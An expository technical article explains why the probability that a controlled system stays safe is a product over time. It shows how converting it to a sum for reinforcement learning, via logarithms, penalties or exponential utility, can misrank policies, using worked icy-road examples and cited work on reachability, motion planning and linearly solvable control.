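# Turning the probability of staying safe into a sum that reinforcement learning can optimise

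## Why the probability of staying safe is a product over time

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions to take. In its standard methods, each step brings a numerical reward, and the system learns to make the sum of these rewards large. Staying safe, however, requires every step to be safe. A drone that flies correctly for 999 steps and hits a building on the thousandth has not stayed safe. The probability of staying safe is therefore a product, found by multiplying together the probability that each step is safe given that all earlier steps were.

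Most of the available algorithms optimise a sum, so engineers who want to use them to train a controller that stays safe with high probability must first turn the product into a sum. Some of the usual conversions change which controller comes out best. Control theorists study the same probability as stochastic reachability, and its applications include air traffic control.

### Rewards that add up

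The usual model of the learning problem is the Markov decision process. At each step the system, called the agent, is in some state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The new state may be partly random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. This is the Markov property. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, treats it as a requirement on the state, which must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

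A policy is a rule that assigns to each state the probabilities of the possible actions. The return is the sum of the rewards along one trajectory,

$$G = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T,$$

where T, the horizon, is the number of steps that count. (Many methods also shrink later rewards by a discount factor below 1. Here it stays at 1.) The value function $v_k(x)$ is the expected return from step k onwards for an agent in state x that follows a given policy. Since a sum splits into its first term and the rest, the value function satisfies the Bellman equation:

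$$v_k(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{k+1} + v_{k+1}(X_{k+1}) \mid X_k = x\right].$$

A large share of reinforcement learning algorithms are based on this equation. After each observed step, they add its reward to the current estimate for the next state and move the estimate for the present state towards that total, without waiting for the trajectory to end.

The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, even when the terms depend on one another. So if rewards depend on states, the expected return depends only on how likely each state is at each step, not on which states occur together on the same trajectory. The probability of staying safe does depend on which states occur together.

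Sutton and Barto's chapter presents the hypothesis that every goal amounts to maximising the expected cumulative sum of some reward signal. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) treats the sum as one option among several. It derives the Bellman equations from the step-by-step generation and aggregation of rewards, and obtains counterparts for other aggregates, such as a discounted maximum. A backward recursion therefore does not need addition, although the standard algorithms do.

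### The safety probability and its recursion

Fix a safe set, meaning the states in which the system counts as safe. The safety probability is the probability that every state up to the horizon lies in the safe set, and the failure probability is one minus that. Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, write it with indicators. Let $\mathbf{1}[x \text{ safe}]$ equal 1 if x is in the safe set and 0 if it is not. Multiply the indicators along a trajectory and the result is 1 if the system was safe throughout, and 0 if it left the safe set even once. The expectation of a variable that takes only the values 0 and 1 is the probability of the 1, so

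$$P(\text{safe up to } T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{k=0}^{T} \mathbf{1}[X_k \text{ safe}]\right].$$

To compute this for a fixed policy, work backwards. At the horizon only the last state is left to check, so $V_T(x) = \mathbf{1}[x \text{ safe}]$. At an earlier step k, in a known state x, the indicator for x is a known number and comes out of the expectation. The Markov property makes the remaining product depend on the past only through x, and its expectation is the average of $V_{k+1}$ over the possible next states. With a free choice of action, the best achievable probability obeys

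$$V_k(x) = \mathbf{1}[x \text{ safe}] \cdot \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\left[V_{k+1}(X_{k+1}) \mid X_k = x,\ a\right].$$

The factor in front is 0 or 1, so a better continuation cannot lower the product, and the maximum can be moved inside the product and taken one step at a time. Abate and colleagues prove this by induction for hybrid systems, whose state combines a discrete mode (heater on or off) with continuous quantities (temperatures). With continuous choices, a best action may not exist, but policies can come arbitrarily close to the best value. With finitely many actions, a maximally safe policy always exists. Abate and colleagues also write the failure probability as the expectation of a maximum of "unsafe" indicators and derive a separate recursion for it. They show that its value is one minus the value above at every state and step, so minimising failure and maximising safety are the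 same problem.

In an unsafe state the value is 0, whatever happens next. The recursion gives no credit for recovery.

Their example is a heating controller for two rooms. It can heat only one room at a time, the ambient temperature is 6 °C, and both rooms must stay between 17.5 and 22 °C for 600 minutes, divided into ten-minute steps. A command to switch modes works with probability 0.8. With probability 0.1 nothing changes, and with probability 0.1 the system switches to a mode that wasn't commanded. The recursion yields a policy and a map showing the regions of starting temperatures from which the best achievable probability of staying safe is at least 0.5, 0.6 and so on up to 0.97. These regions shrink as the required probability rises. The best policy hardly changes from step to step until the last few steps.

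Small risks compound because the probabilities of staying safe at each step multiply. If a system that has been safe so far stays safe at each next step with probability 0.999, it stays safe for 1,000 steps with probability $0.999^{1000}$, about 0.37. By step 693, it is more likely than not to have failed. To reach 0.99 over the same 1,000 steps, the risk per step has to fall to about one in 100,000. Even a safety probability of 0.97 over 60 steps corresponds to a constant probability of about 0.9995 of staying safe at each step.

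### Two policies with the same risk at every step

The powers in the last paragraph rely on the risk being the same at every step for every system that reaches that step. Without this assumption, three quantities are easy to confuse, and a small example shows how they differ.

An agent makes one move, which carries no risk itself, and then goes through two steps at risk. If a step turns out unsafe, the agent carries on to the next one regardless, like a car that skids off the road and drives back onto it. It can choose between two policies:

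- **Steady** makes each of the two steps unsafe with probability 0.2, independently.
- **Gamble** leads with equal chance to a state with no risk at all or to a state in which each step is unsafe with probability 0.4, independently.

Steady is a road with some ice everywhere. Gamble is a road that the council has either gritted from end to end or forgotten.

Under Steady, the safety probability is 0.8² = 0.64. Under Gamble, the recursion gives the state with no risk the value 1 and the risky state the value 0.6² = 0.36, so the safety probability is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.36 = 0.68. Gamble is safer even though each step taken alone is safe with probability 0.8 under both policies (for Gamble, 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.8). This is because unsafe steps occur together in the same trajectory more often under Gamble, and a second unsafe step doesn't add another failure.

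| Quantity | Steady | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation of the product (the safety probability) | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Product of the unconditional per-step probabilities | 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.64 |
| Product of the probabilities conditioned on safety so far | 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.8 · 0.85 = 0.68 |

The product of unconditional probabilities treats the steps as independent. Under Gamble they are not, and the product is lower than the true probability of staying safe. In other cases it is too high. For example, if a coin toss decides which one of two steps will be unsafe, each step is safe with probability 0.5 and the product is 0.25, but the true probability of staying safe is zero.

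Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this product to write two of the seven types of safety constraint they compare. It causes no error here because both types require safety at every step with probability exactly 1. Every factor is 1 if and only if the whole trajectory is safe with probability 1, whatever the dependence between steps. When the required probability is below 1, this equivalence fails, so the product cannot replace a joint chance constraint, which the survey lists separately and which bounds the probability that the trajectory contains any unsafe state.

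The product is correct if each factor is conditioned on the earlier steps having been safe. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that all steps are safe equals the chance that the first is safe, times the chance that the second is safe given that the first was, and so on. This gives the 0.85 in the table. Before the first risky step, the agent is on the gritted road with probability 0.5. A safe first step is evidence for the gritted road and raises that probability to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The second step is then safe with probability 0.625 · 1 + 0.375 · 0.6 = 0.85. The hazard at the second step is the probability of a first violation there, given safety so far, which is 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

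This factorisation is exact and has one factor per step. However, as *Physics-informed RL for Maximal Safety Probability Estimation* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2024) points out, each factor is conditioned on all the earlier steps, so it is not a function of the current state. This makes it hard to give the factors to a learning algorithm one by one. In the example, no state has a survival probability of 0.85. An agent survives the next step with probability 1 on the gritted road and 0.6 on the forgotten road, and 0.85 is the average over the agents that survived the first step. Changing the odds of the first move would change this average, even though the survival probability on each road would stay the same.

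The 1 and the 0.6 are per-step survival probabilities, each the probability that the next step is safe given the current state and action. Each does belong to a state, but multiplying such probabilities gives the safety probability only if we then average the products correctly over trajectories, which is the original problem.

### What a standard algorithm does with a safety indicator

A simple reward scheme gives the agent 1 for each safe step and 0 for each unsafe one. A standard algorithm then maximises the expected number of safe steps, which is 1.6 for both Steady and Gamble. With a reward of a for a safe step and b for an unsafe one, both policies have an expected return of 2 · (0.8a + 0.2b), so no choice of a and b will make the algorithm prefer the safer policy. A penalty for entering the forgotten road would separate them, but setting the right penalty requires knowing that this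 road has a safety probability of 0.36, which is the kind of number the algorithm was supposed to compute.

Ending the episode at the first failure helps, but is not always enough. The chapter by Sutton and Barto describes the classic task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, with a reward of +1 for every step before the pole falls, so that the return is the number of steps until failure. Maximising this return is a sensible objective, but it differs from maximising the probability of staying safe. With a horizon of 200 steps, a policy that always drops the pole after 150 steps earns 150. A policy that drops it at once half the time, and otherwise keeps it up for all 200 steps, earns 100 on average. The first policy has the higher return, but its probability of staying safe for all 200 steps is 0, compared with 0.5 for the second.

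Safety is one of several objectives that are not sums of rewards. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) collects a range of them, including the minimum, maximum and product of rewards. It gives the example of a two-step process where the aim is to maximise the expected minimum of two rewards. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The best second action depends on the first reward, so an algorithm that looks only at the current state, with no record of that reward, cannot find the best policy.

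One could keep the product and change the algorithm instead, replacing addition in the Bellman equation with multiplication. Dynamic programming, the backward computation that solved the heating problem, still works this way when the transition probabilities are known. *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lesser and Oishi, 2014) keeps the product even for a controller that observes its state only through noisy measurements. To choose its actions, that controller needs both a probability distribution over the present state, given the measurements, and the probability that all the earlier states were safe.

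They then compared their results with those of an additive version, which turns the product into an exact sum by adding a binary "safe so far" variable to the state, and found the two equivalent. They say the additive form moves the complexity from the cost function into the state, and that its only advantage is being familiar and well studied. That advantage is considerable for anyone who has to learn from samples. Nägele and colleagues note that once the objective is a sum in a standard Markov decision process, the convergence proofs for Q-learning (a standard method that learns the value of each action from observed steps) and existing software both apply without changes.

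## Why adding up logarithms can rank policies wrongly

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so taking logarithms seems a natural way to turn a safety probability into a return. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) teaches this as the "log trick". For independent events with fixed probabilities, the logarithm of the joint probability is a sum, so the computer doesn't have to multiply many small numbers, whose product can round to zero. Taking the logarithm doesn't move the maximum, because a larger number has a larger logarithm.

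That last property carries over to safety: the policy with the highest safety probability also has the highest log safety probability. But the safety probability is the expectation of a product, so the logarithm goes on the outside:

$$\ln P(\text{safe up to } T) = \ln \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{k=0}^{T}\mathbf{1}[X_k \text{ safe}]\right].$$

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the expectation of a sum, so the logarithm must go inside the expectation. Moving it there from outside changes the quantity being maximised, and sometimes changes which policy ranks best.

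### The logarithm of an indicator

The logarithm of the safety indicator is 0 for a safe step and minus infinity for an unsafe one. A single violation makes the return minus infinity, so any policy that fails with positive probability has an expected return of minus infinity. A policy that fails once in a million trajectories therefore ranks the same as one that always fails. Only a policy that never fails ranks higher, and in many noisy systems no such policy exists.

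### Survival probabilities and the Jensen gap

In *On Reward Function for Survival*, Yoshida (2016) models an artificial animal that has to keep quantities such as its energy level within bounds. Yoshida gives every state a probability, always above zero, that the animal is still alive one step later, rather than drawing a sharp line between life and death. The reward is the logarithm of this probability. It is finite because the probability is never zero, and it depends only on the current state, so a standard algorithm can use it.

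Write $s_k$ for the per-step survival probability at step k, and Y for the product of all the $s_k$ along one trajectory. If a violation does not alter how the state moves on, as in Yoshida's derivation and on the icy roads of the earlier example, the safety probability is the average of Y over trajectories. The expected return is the average of ln Y. The curve of the logarithm bends downwards, so the average of the logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. This is Jensen's inequality:

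$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \ln s_k\Big] = \mathbb{E}[\ln Y] \;\le\; \ln \mathbb{E}[Y] = \ln P(\text{safe up to } T).$$

The difference between the two sides, called the Jensen gap, varies from policy to policy, which is how the ranking goes wrong. On the icy roads, the probability of surviving each step is 0.8 under Steady and either 1 or 0.6 under Gamble, depending on the road.

| | Steady | Gamble |
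|---|---|---|
| Expected sum of logs | 2 ln 0.8 = −0.446 | 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 2 ln 0.6 = −0.511 |
| Log of the safety probability | ln 0.64 = −0.446 | ln 0.68 = −0.386 |
| Jensen gap | 0 | 0.125 |

Maximising the expected log sum selects Steady, although Gamble is safer. More data would not help, since the error lies in the objective. When Y varies little around its mean μ, the gap is roughly Var(Y)/(2μ²), so the expected log sum is close to the log safety probability minus a penalty for uneven risk. (Taking the exponential of each trajectory's log sum before averaging would bring back the safety probability, but the objective would then no longer be an expected sum.)

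Yoshida's derivation also shows that the gap exactly equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the trajectories the policy produces and the trajectories of the survivors. Under Gamble, half of all agents take the gritted road, but the share among agents that stay safe is 0.5/0.68, or about 0.74. The divergence of the 50–50 split from the 74–26 split is 0.125, which is the gap in the table. Under Steady, the divergence is zero because all agents, including the survivors, take the same road.

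The lower bound is still useful in safety work, since an expected log sum of −0.01 guarantees a safety probability of at least $e^{-0.01}$, about 0.99. But it can misrank policies much more badly than it does on the icy roads. Suppose policy A has a 0.01 probability of reaching a state where the chance of surviving the next step is one in a billion, and otherwise carries no risk. Policy B takes a single step with survival probability 0.9. A fails in about 1% of trajectories and B in 10%. The expected log sums are 0.01 · ln(10⁻⁹) = −0.207 for A and ln 0.9 = −0.105 for B, so B ranks first even though it is about ten times as likely to fail. This happens because the logarithm of a survival probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, while the failure probability can't rise above 1.

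A lower bound on the probabilities limits this effect. *TraCeS* (2025) presents a method for learning, from labels on whole trajectories, how much each step contributes to a violation. The method keeps the probability estimated for every trajectory above some ε > 0. The gap is then at most Var(Y)/(2ε²), which is itself at most (1 − ε)²/(8ε²). According to the paper, the variance should fall as training goes on, which would shrink the gap.

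For Gamble, with ε = 0.36, the bound is 0.395, about three times the true gap. With ε = 0.01, the worst-case bound is about 1,225, which is useless because the gap cannot exceed −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 with that floor. A falling variance doesn't show that the ranking was right either. An algorithm that maximises expected logarithms moves towards policies with even risk, so the variance may fall because the algorithm has discarded a safer policy whose risk was less even.

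A reward that misranks some policies can still lead to useful behaviour. In Yoshida's test, an agent on a 3 × 3 grid has a battery that loses one unit per step. Eating one kind of object recharges it, and eating the other halves the chance of surviving the next step. The survival probability is also multiplied by exp(−(E − 60)²/1000), which falls as the battery level E moves away from 60. The logarithm of this factor is a quadratic penalty, −(E − 60)²/1000. Using a standard value-learning algorithm, the agent learned to keep the battery near 60 and avoid the harmful objects. Its median lifetime grew with training, while an agent that acted at random never got past about 25 steps. Yoshida compared the learner only with this random agent, so the test doesn't show how close it came to the best possible survival probability.

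### Exact factors that do not fit a reward

One could avoid the Jensen gap by taking logarithms of the exact factors that the chain rule gives. From a starting state x,

$$\ln P(\text{safe up to } T) = \sum_{k=0}^{T} \ln P(X_k \text{ safe} \mid X_0, \dots, X_{k-1} \text{ safe},\ X_0 = x).$$

For Gamble this gives ln 0.8 + ln 0.85 = −0.386, the correct value of ln 0.68. Hoshino and Nakahira still reject the log scale for safety probabilities, because a reward must be a function of the current state and these factors are not.

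The factors also depend on the policy. If the first move led to the gritted road nine times out of ten, the two factors would become 0.96 and 0.975. A reward built from them would have to change every time the algorithm improved the policy, whereas a Markov decision process has a fixed reward function.

This objection and the Jensen gap both come from the order of averaging and taking the logarithm. Taking the logarithm of the average over states is exact, but the result doesn't belong to any single state, so it can't serve as a reward. We get a proper reward if we take the logarithm in each state before averaging, but the result is then only a lower bound on the exact value.

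In practice, engineers often use a different average, the unconditional probability that the system is safe at step k, because they can get it directly from a model that predicts the state at each future time. In the example, this probability is 0.8 at both steps under both policies, so both policies have the same log sum, −0.446.

In *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2017) approximate the safety probability by the product of these unconditional probabilities, which ignores the dependence between steps. In one variant, they replace the product with its logarithm and state that this keeps the same maximum. That is true when the product is maximised alone, but their controller maximises task reward plus a weighted safety term, and taking the logarithm of only the safety term shifts the balance between the two.

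Polymenakos and colleagues tested the variants on a car that has to cross a junction without hitting another car. The logarithmic variant failed to find a sufficiently safe controller in 4 of 32 runs. The plain product never failed in this way, and they suspect that the logarithm made the optimisation harder. The logarithmic variant caused fewer collisions (4 against 12), but in only about half as many trials (166 against 327).

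In robot motion planning, multiplying unconditional probabilities can give a collision estimate far from the true value. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, simulated a robot with a true collision probability of about 1%. Multiplying the unconditional probabilities at successive waypoints gave an estimate of about 20%. Approximate conditioning on earlier safety reduced the estimate to about 2%, although in other examples that method was still off by a factor of five or more.

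Adding waypoints makes the estimate worse. A robot that strays towards an obstacle is in danger at several neighbouring waypoints at once, and the product includes a factor below 1 for each of them, so it counts the same near miss several times. As the spacing shrinks, the estimated collision probability tends to 1 however safe the path is, as *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) also points out. The log sum tends to minus infinity.

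Janson and colleagues accept that such estimates may still rank paths well by relative risk, which would be enough for a planner that only minimises risk. But a planner with a fixed limit on the collision probability needs the absolute probability. De Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2023) write in *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* that an overestimate can leave the planner with no acceptable path, so the robot freezes. They instead sample whole obstacle trajectories, which preserves the dependence between steps.

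### Cases where the log sum is correct

The Jensen gap is zero when Y, the product of survival probabilities, is the same on every trajectory that a policy can produce. This happens, for example, when the actions fix the sequence of states and only the failures are random, because there is then only one sequence of survival probabilities.

The log sum is also exact when the path is random, as long as the path doesn't affect the survival probabilities. For example, a drone might fly a fixed list of manoeuvres, each with a known chance of motor failure. Wind pushes the drone about, but its position doesn't affect those chances.

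The expected sum of logarithms can give the wrong safety probability even when the steps are independent. Suppose that on each of two steps the road is equally likely to be gritted or forgotten, independently of the other step, and that the agent sees which before it drives on. Each step is safe with probability 1 if the road is gritted and 0.6 if it is forgotten, which averages to 0.8, so the probability of staying safe on both steps is 0.8² = 0.64. If the reward is ln 1 for a gritted road and ln 0.6 for a forgotten one, the expected sum is −0.511, which corresponds to a probability of 0.6. To get 0.64, the reward must average 1 and 0.6 within each step before taking the logarithm.

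Route planning is the classic case where the method works. In a communication network whose nodes fail independently, the most reliable route is a shortest path (Zhang and Modiano, 2017, *Robust Routing in Interdependent Networks*). If a node with failure probability p is given the length −ln(1 − p), the lengths along a route add up to minus the log of the route's reliability. A route through three nodes with p = 0.01 has length 0.030, so it is more reliable than a route through one node with p = 0.04, which has length 0.041. An ordinary shortest-path algorithm finds the best route because the probabilities are fixed numbers and the route is deterministic.

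Chang and Amir (2012), in *Reachability Under Uncertainty*, add a hidden variable that makes links fail together, such as a software flaw that several machines share. Given its value, the links fail independently. Gamble has this structure, with the road as the hidden variable. The average of the log reliability over the hidden variable is still a sum over links, so dynamic programming can maximise it efficiently. By Jensen's inequality, however, the maximum of this average is only a lower bound on the log reliability of the best route.

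The true reliability does not add up in this way, because the best way to reach an intermediate point may not be part of the best complete route. Suppose the hidden variable is 1 or 2 with equal chance, and the last link works only if it is 1. For the first link there are two candidates:

- One works with probability 0.7 whatever the hidden variable is.
- The other always works if the variable is 1 and works with probability 0.3 if it is 2, which makes 0.65 on average.

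The 0.7 link is better on its own, but once the last link is added, the complete route through the 0.7 link has a reliability of 0.35, compared with 0.5 for the route through the 0.65 link.

Chang and Amir prove that finding the most reliable route is NP-complete, which makes an efficient general algorithm very unlikely. Their proof covers routes that the planner fixes in advance, without seeing the hidden variable. An agent that observes its state can still use the backward recursion for the safety probability.

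### Small risks

For a per-step risk h,

$$-\ln(1-h) = h + \frac{h^2}{2} + \frac{h^3}{3} + \dots,$$

so h falls short of −ln(1 − h) by at most h²/(2(1 − h)). At h = 0.01 the logarithm gives 0.01005, and at h = 0.4, the risk on the forgotten road, it gives 0.511. When all the risks are small, the expected log sum is almost exactly minus the expected number of unsafe steps.

If the total risk is small, the probability of failure is close to the sum of the individual failure probabilities. Zhang and Modiano prove a version of this for networks in which each node depends on suppliers, as routers depend on power stations. If a route has m nodes, each with its own single supplier, and every supplier fails independently with probability p, the sum mp exceeds the route's failure probability by at most a fraction mp/2 of the sum. For 20 nodes and p = 0.001, the error is at most 1% of the sum.

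Nodes that share a supplier fail together, so Zhang and Modiano count them once, but a sum of logarithms over nodes counts each of them. If each power station fails with probability p = 0.001, a route through ten routers on one station fails with probability 0.001, and a route through five routers with a station each fails with probability of about 0.005. The log sum wrongly ranks the five-router route as safer because it has fewer nodes, and it would do so however small p was.

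Even when the risk at each step is small, adding up logarithms can rank policies badly over a long horizon. If Steady has a risk of 0.001 per step and the forgotten road has a risk of 0.002, the failure probabilities over two steps are 0.001999 for Steady and 0.001998 for Gamble, so wrongly choosing Steady adds one failure per million trajectories. Over 1,000 steps, the expected log sums are −1.0005 for Steady and −1.0010 for Gamble. The sum still slightly favours Steady, even though its probability of staying safe is only 0.37, compared with 0.57 for Gamble.

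### A floor under the logarithm

A common repair for the infinite logarithm of an indicator is to replace ln 0 by ln ε for some small ε. If the episode also ends at the first violation, a trajectory contains at most one unsafe step. Its return is ln ε if it fails and 0 if it does not, so

$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \ln \varepsilon \cdot P(\text{failure}).$$

Since ln ε is a negative constant, this ranks policies correctly for every ε between 0 and 1. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the expected return is −4.97 for Steady and −4.42 for Gamble. Replacing ln ε with a penalty of −1 gives −0.36 and −0.32, which is the same ranking, so the logarithm only sets the size of the penalty. That size matters only when there is also a task reward, in which case lowering ε from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² doubles the weight on safety.

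The ranking is correct because the episode ends at the first violation. If the agent carried on, every further unsafe step would add another ln ε to the return, and the expected return would be ln ε times the average number of unsafe steps. Both policies average 0.4 unsafe steps, so both would get −5.53.

If per-step survival probabilities are given a floor of ε, the choice of ε can decide how policies rank. For policy A, which fails in 1% of trajectories, the expected log sum becomes 0.01 · ln ε. For policy B, which fails in 10%, it stays at −0.105. A ranks above B only if ε is greater than about 0.000027.

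Ending the episode at death does not correct the ranking produced by the logarithms of survival probabilities either. Yoshida's derivation adds up rewards over all T steps, but the training episodes ended at death, so an agent that died early avoided the negative rewards of later steps. On the two icy roads, ending at death makes the expected log sums 1.8 · ln 0.8 = −0.402 for Steady and 0.8 · ln 0.6 = −0.409 for Gamble, so Steady still ranks first.

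If the reward is −(1 − s), minus the risk of the coming step, instead of ln s, the expected returns become −0.36 and −0.32, exactly minus the failure probabilities. This is because the risks at each step, weighted by the chance of getting that far safely, add up to the failure probability. The small-risk approximation therefore works better than the logarithm it approximates, even at risks of 0.2 and 0.4.

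## When a logarithm does give an exact sum

The expected sum of logarithms misranks policies because it averages ln Y over trajectories, where Y is the product of the survival probabilities along one trajectory. Averaging Y itself gives the safety probability. To keep the sum as well, let each step add a cost of −ln s, where s is the per-step survival probability, and write C for the total. A riskless step costs 0, a step on the forgotten road costs −ln 0.6 = 0.511, and a step that is certain to be unsafe costs infinity. Since Y = exp(−C) on every trajectory,

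$$P(\text{safe up to } T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\exp(-C)\right].$$

As before, this assumes that a violation does not change how the state evolves. Infinite costs make the plain log sum unusable, but they cause no problem here because exp(−∞) is 0.

### Exponential utility

Control theorists have worked with objectives of this form for half a century. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, maximised the "certain equivalent" of the total reward, which is the fixed amount that a decision-maker values as highly as the random total. They assumed constant risk sensitivity, meaning that the decision-maker's attitude to further risk does not depend on how much reward has already come in. For a return G and a risk parameter β, the certain equivalent is

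$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[\exp(\beta G)\right].$$

As β tends to 0, this approaches the ordinary expected return. With G = −C and β = 1, it exactly equals the log of the safety probability.

Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use this sign convention and describe an agent with positive β as risk-seeking. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, give β the opposite sign and remark that the field has no agreed convention. Either way, maximising the safety probability counts as risk-seeking. That sounds perverse, but the "risk" in question is variation in C. Write m for the mean of C. For small deviations from m, the average of exp(−(C − m)) is about 1 + Var(C)/2, and so

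$$\ln \mathbb{E}[\exp(-C)] \approx -\mathbb{E}[C] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(C)}{2}.$$

The plain log sum keeps the first term and drops the second, which increases with the variance of C. Under Gamble, C is 0 or 1.022 with equal chance, so its mean is 0.511 and its variance is 0.261. The two-term approximation gives −0.380, close to the true −0.386. Steady has no variance and stays at −0.446, so the variance term is enough to rank Gamble first.

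Using the two-term formula as an objective in general would be a mistake. Policy A from earlier has a 1% chance of meeting a step with a one-in-a-billion chance of survival. Its mean cost is 0.207 and half its variance is 2.126, so the formula gives +1.92, the logarithm of an impossible probability of 6.8.

The risk parameter β must also be exactly 1. A policy that leads with equal chance to a riskless state or to certain failure has a safety probability of 0.5, lower than Steady's 0.64. But at β = 2 its certain equivalent is ½ ln 0.5 = −0.347, higher than Steady's −0.446, so the less safe policy ranks first. In most applications β is a matter of preference, but an engineer who wants the safety probability cannot tune it.

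### A multiplicative Bellman equation

Let $V_k(x)$ be the best achievable probability of surviving from step k onwards. The backward argument used for the heating controller applies again, with a survival probability in place of the 0-or-1 indicator:

$$V_k(x) = \max_a\; s(x,a)\; \mathbb{E}\left[V_{k+1}(X_{k+1}) \mid X_k = x,\ a\right],$$

with V = 1 after the last step. Now take logarithms and write L = ln V:

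$$L_k(x) = \max_a \left\{ \ln s(x,a) + \ln \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(L_{k+1}(X_{k+1})\right) \mid X_k = x,\ a\right] \right\}.$$

This equation adds the reward ln s(x, a), as an ordinary Bellman equation does, but it averages over next states with ln E[exp(L)] instead of E[L]. At Gamble's first move, E[L] is −0.511, as in the plain log sum, and ln E[exp(L)] is the correct −0.386.

The recursion needs no record of past costs, because a cost already incurred multiplies every possible future by the same number. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (Essakine and Vernade, 2026) reports that Marthe and colleagues showed in 2023 that, among risk measures built from a utility function, only the exponential family satisfies such a recursion.

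### An exact sum over a different distribution of paths

A formula named after Gibbs, or after Donsker and Varadhan, removes the exponential altogether. Let P be the distribution of trajectories under a fixed policy, and let Q be any other distribution that gives no probability to trajectories that are impossible under P. Then

$$\ln \mathbb{E}_P[\exp(-C)] = \max_Q \left\{ -\mathbb{E}_Q[C] - \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) \right\},$$

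where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q/P) over trajectories drawn from Q.

The proof takes a few lines. Write Z for E_P[exp(−C)] and define a distribution Q\* by Q\*(τ) = P(τ) exp(−C(τ))/Z for each trajectory τ. Rearranged, this is −C = ln Z + ln(Q\*/P). Substituting it into the right-hand side gives

$$-\mathbb{E}_Q[C] - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \ln Z + \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\ln\frac{Q^*}{P} - \ln\frac{Q}{P}\right] = \ln Z - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*).$$

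A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal. The maximum is therefore ln Z, reached when Q = Q\*.

The factor exp(−C(τ)) is the probability of surviving trajectory τ, and Z is the overall probability of survival, so by Bayes' rule Q\* is the original process conditioned on survival. Setting Q = P instead gives the plain log sum, which is lower than ln Z by KL(P‖Q\*), the same gap that Yoshida found.

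Under Gamble, Q\* gives the gritted road a probability of 0.735, its share among the survivors. The average cost under Q\* is 0.265 · 1.022 = 0.270, and the divergence from the 50–50 split is 0.115. Using unrounded values, the negative of their sum is −0.386, which is ln 0.68.

The divergence splits into a sum over steps, because the probability of a trajectory is a product of transition probabilities. If q(x′|x) and p(x′|x) are the probabilities of moving from x to x′ under Q and P, each step contributes ln s − ln(q/p). The log safety probability is exactly the largest achievable expected sum of these terms. But the expectation is over Q, so an algorithm has to choose the probabilities of the next state to reach the maximum.

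### When the agent can choose the transitions

Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, studied a class of problems in which the agent does choose them. It picks the transition probabilities u(x′|x) directly, and pays a state cost q(x) plus the KL divergence between u and the "passive dynamics" p, which describe how the system moves when left alone. Without the second charge, as *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains, the agent would simply put all the probability on the cheapest state. Let v(x) be the lowest achievable expected total cost and z(x) = exp(−v(x)). Then

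$$z(x) = \exp(-q(x)) \sum_{x'} p(x'|x)\, z(x'), \qquad u^*(x'|x) \propto p(x'|x)\, z(x').$$

The equation for z is linear and contains no search over actions, which is why this approach is called linearly solvable control. If q(x) = −ln s(x), then z(x) is the probability that the uncontrolled system survives, and the best control makes the system move like the uncontrolled runs that survive.

Todorov's smallest example is a fair coin where heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing, and the agent may bias the coin at a cost. The best bias gives heads a probability of 0.27. If we convert the costs to survival probabilities, the agent survives heads with probability 1/e = 0.37 and always survives tails, so 27% of the fair coin's surviving tosses are heads. An agent that maximised only its chance of survival would make every toss tails, but that much bias costs ln 2 = 0.69, more than the best total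 cost of 0.38. Linearly solvable control therefore trades safety against a control cost rather than maximising the controlled system's probability of staying safe.

Todorov's method can be much faster on problems that fit it. It solved a car-on-a-hill problem about 10 times faster than policy iteration and 100 times faster than value iteration, two standard ways to solve a Bellman equation, with control laws that performed equally well. Ordinary problems with a list of actions can be embedded approximately by choosing q and p so that each listed action keeps its original cost. In a machine-repair problem with 100 states and 50 steps, the resulting policy was 0.9% worse than the optimum, compared with 64% for a random policy. Todorov had no general bound on the embedding's error.

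Over a whole trajectory, z is the expectation of exp(−total state cost) under the passive dynamics, so simulating the uncontrolled system is enough to estimate it. Todorov credits Kappen with pioneering such Monte Carlo methods; Kappen published a linear theory for continuous systems in 2005. *Kullback-Leibler control for discrete-time nonlinear systems on continuous spaces* (2022) derives the same kind of linear equation and sampling formula for continuous states in discrete time.

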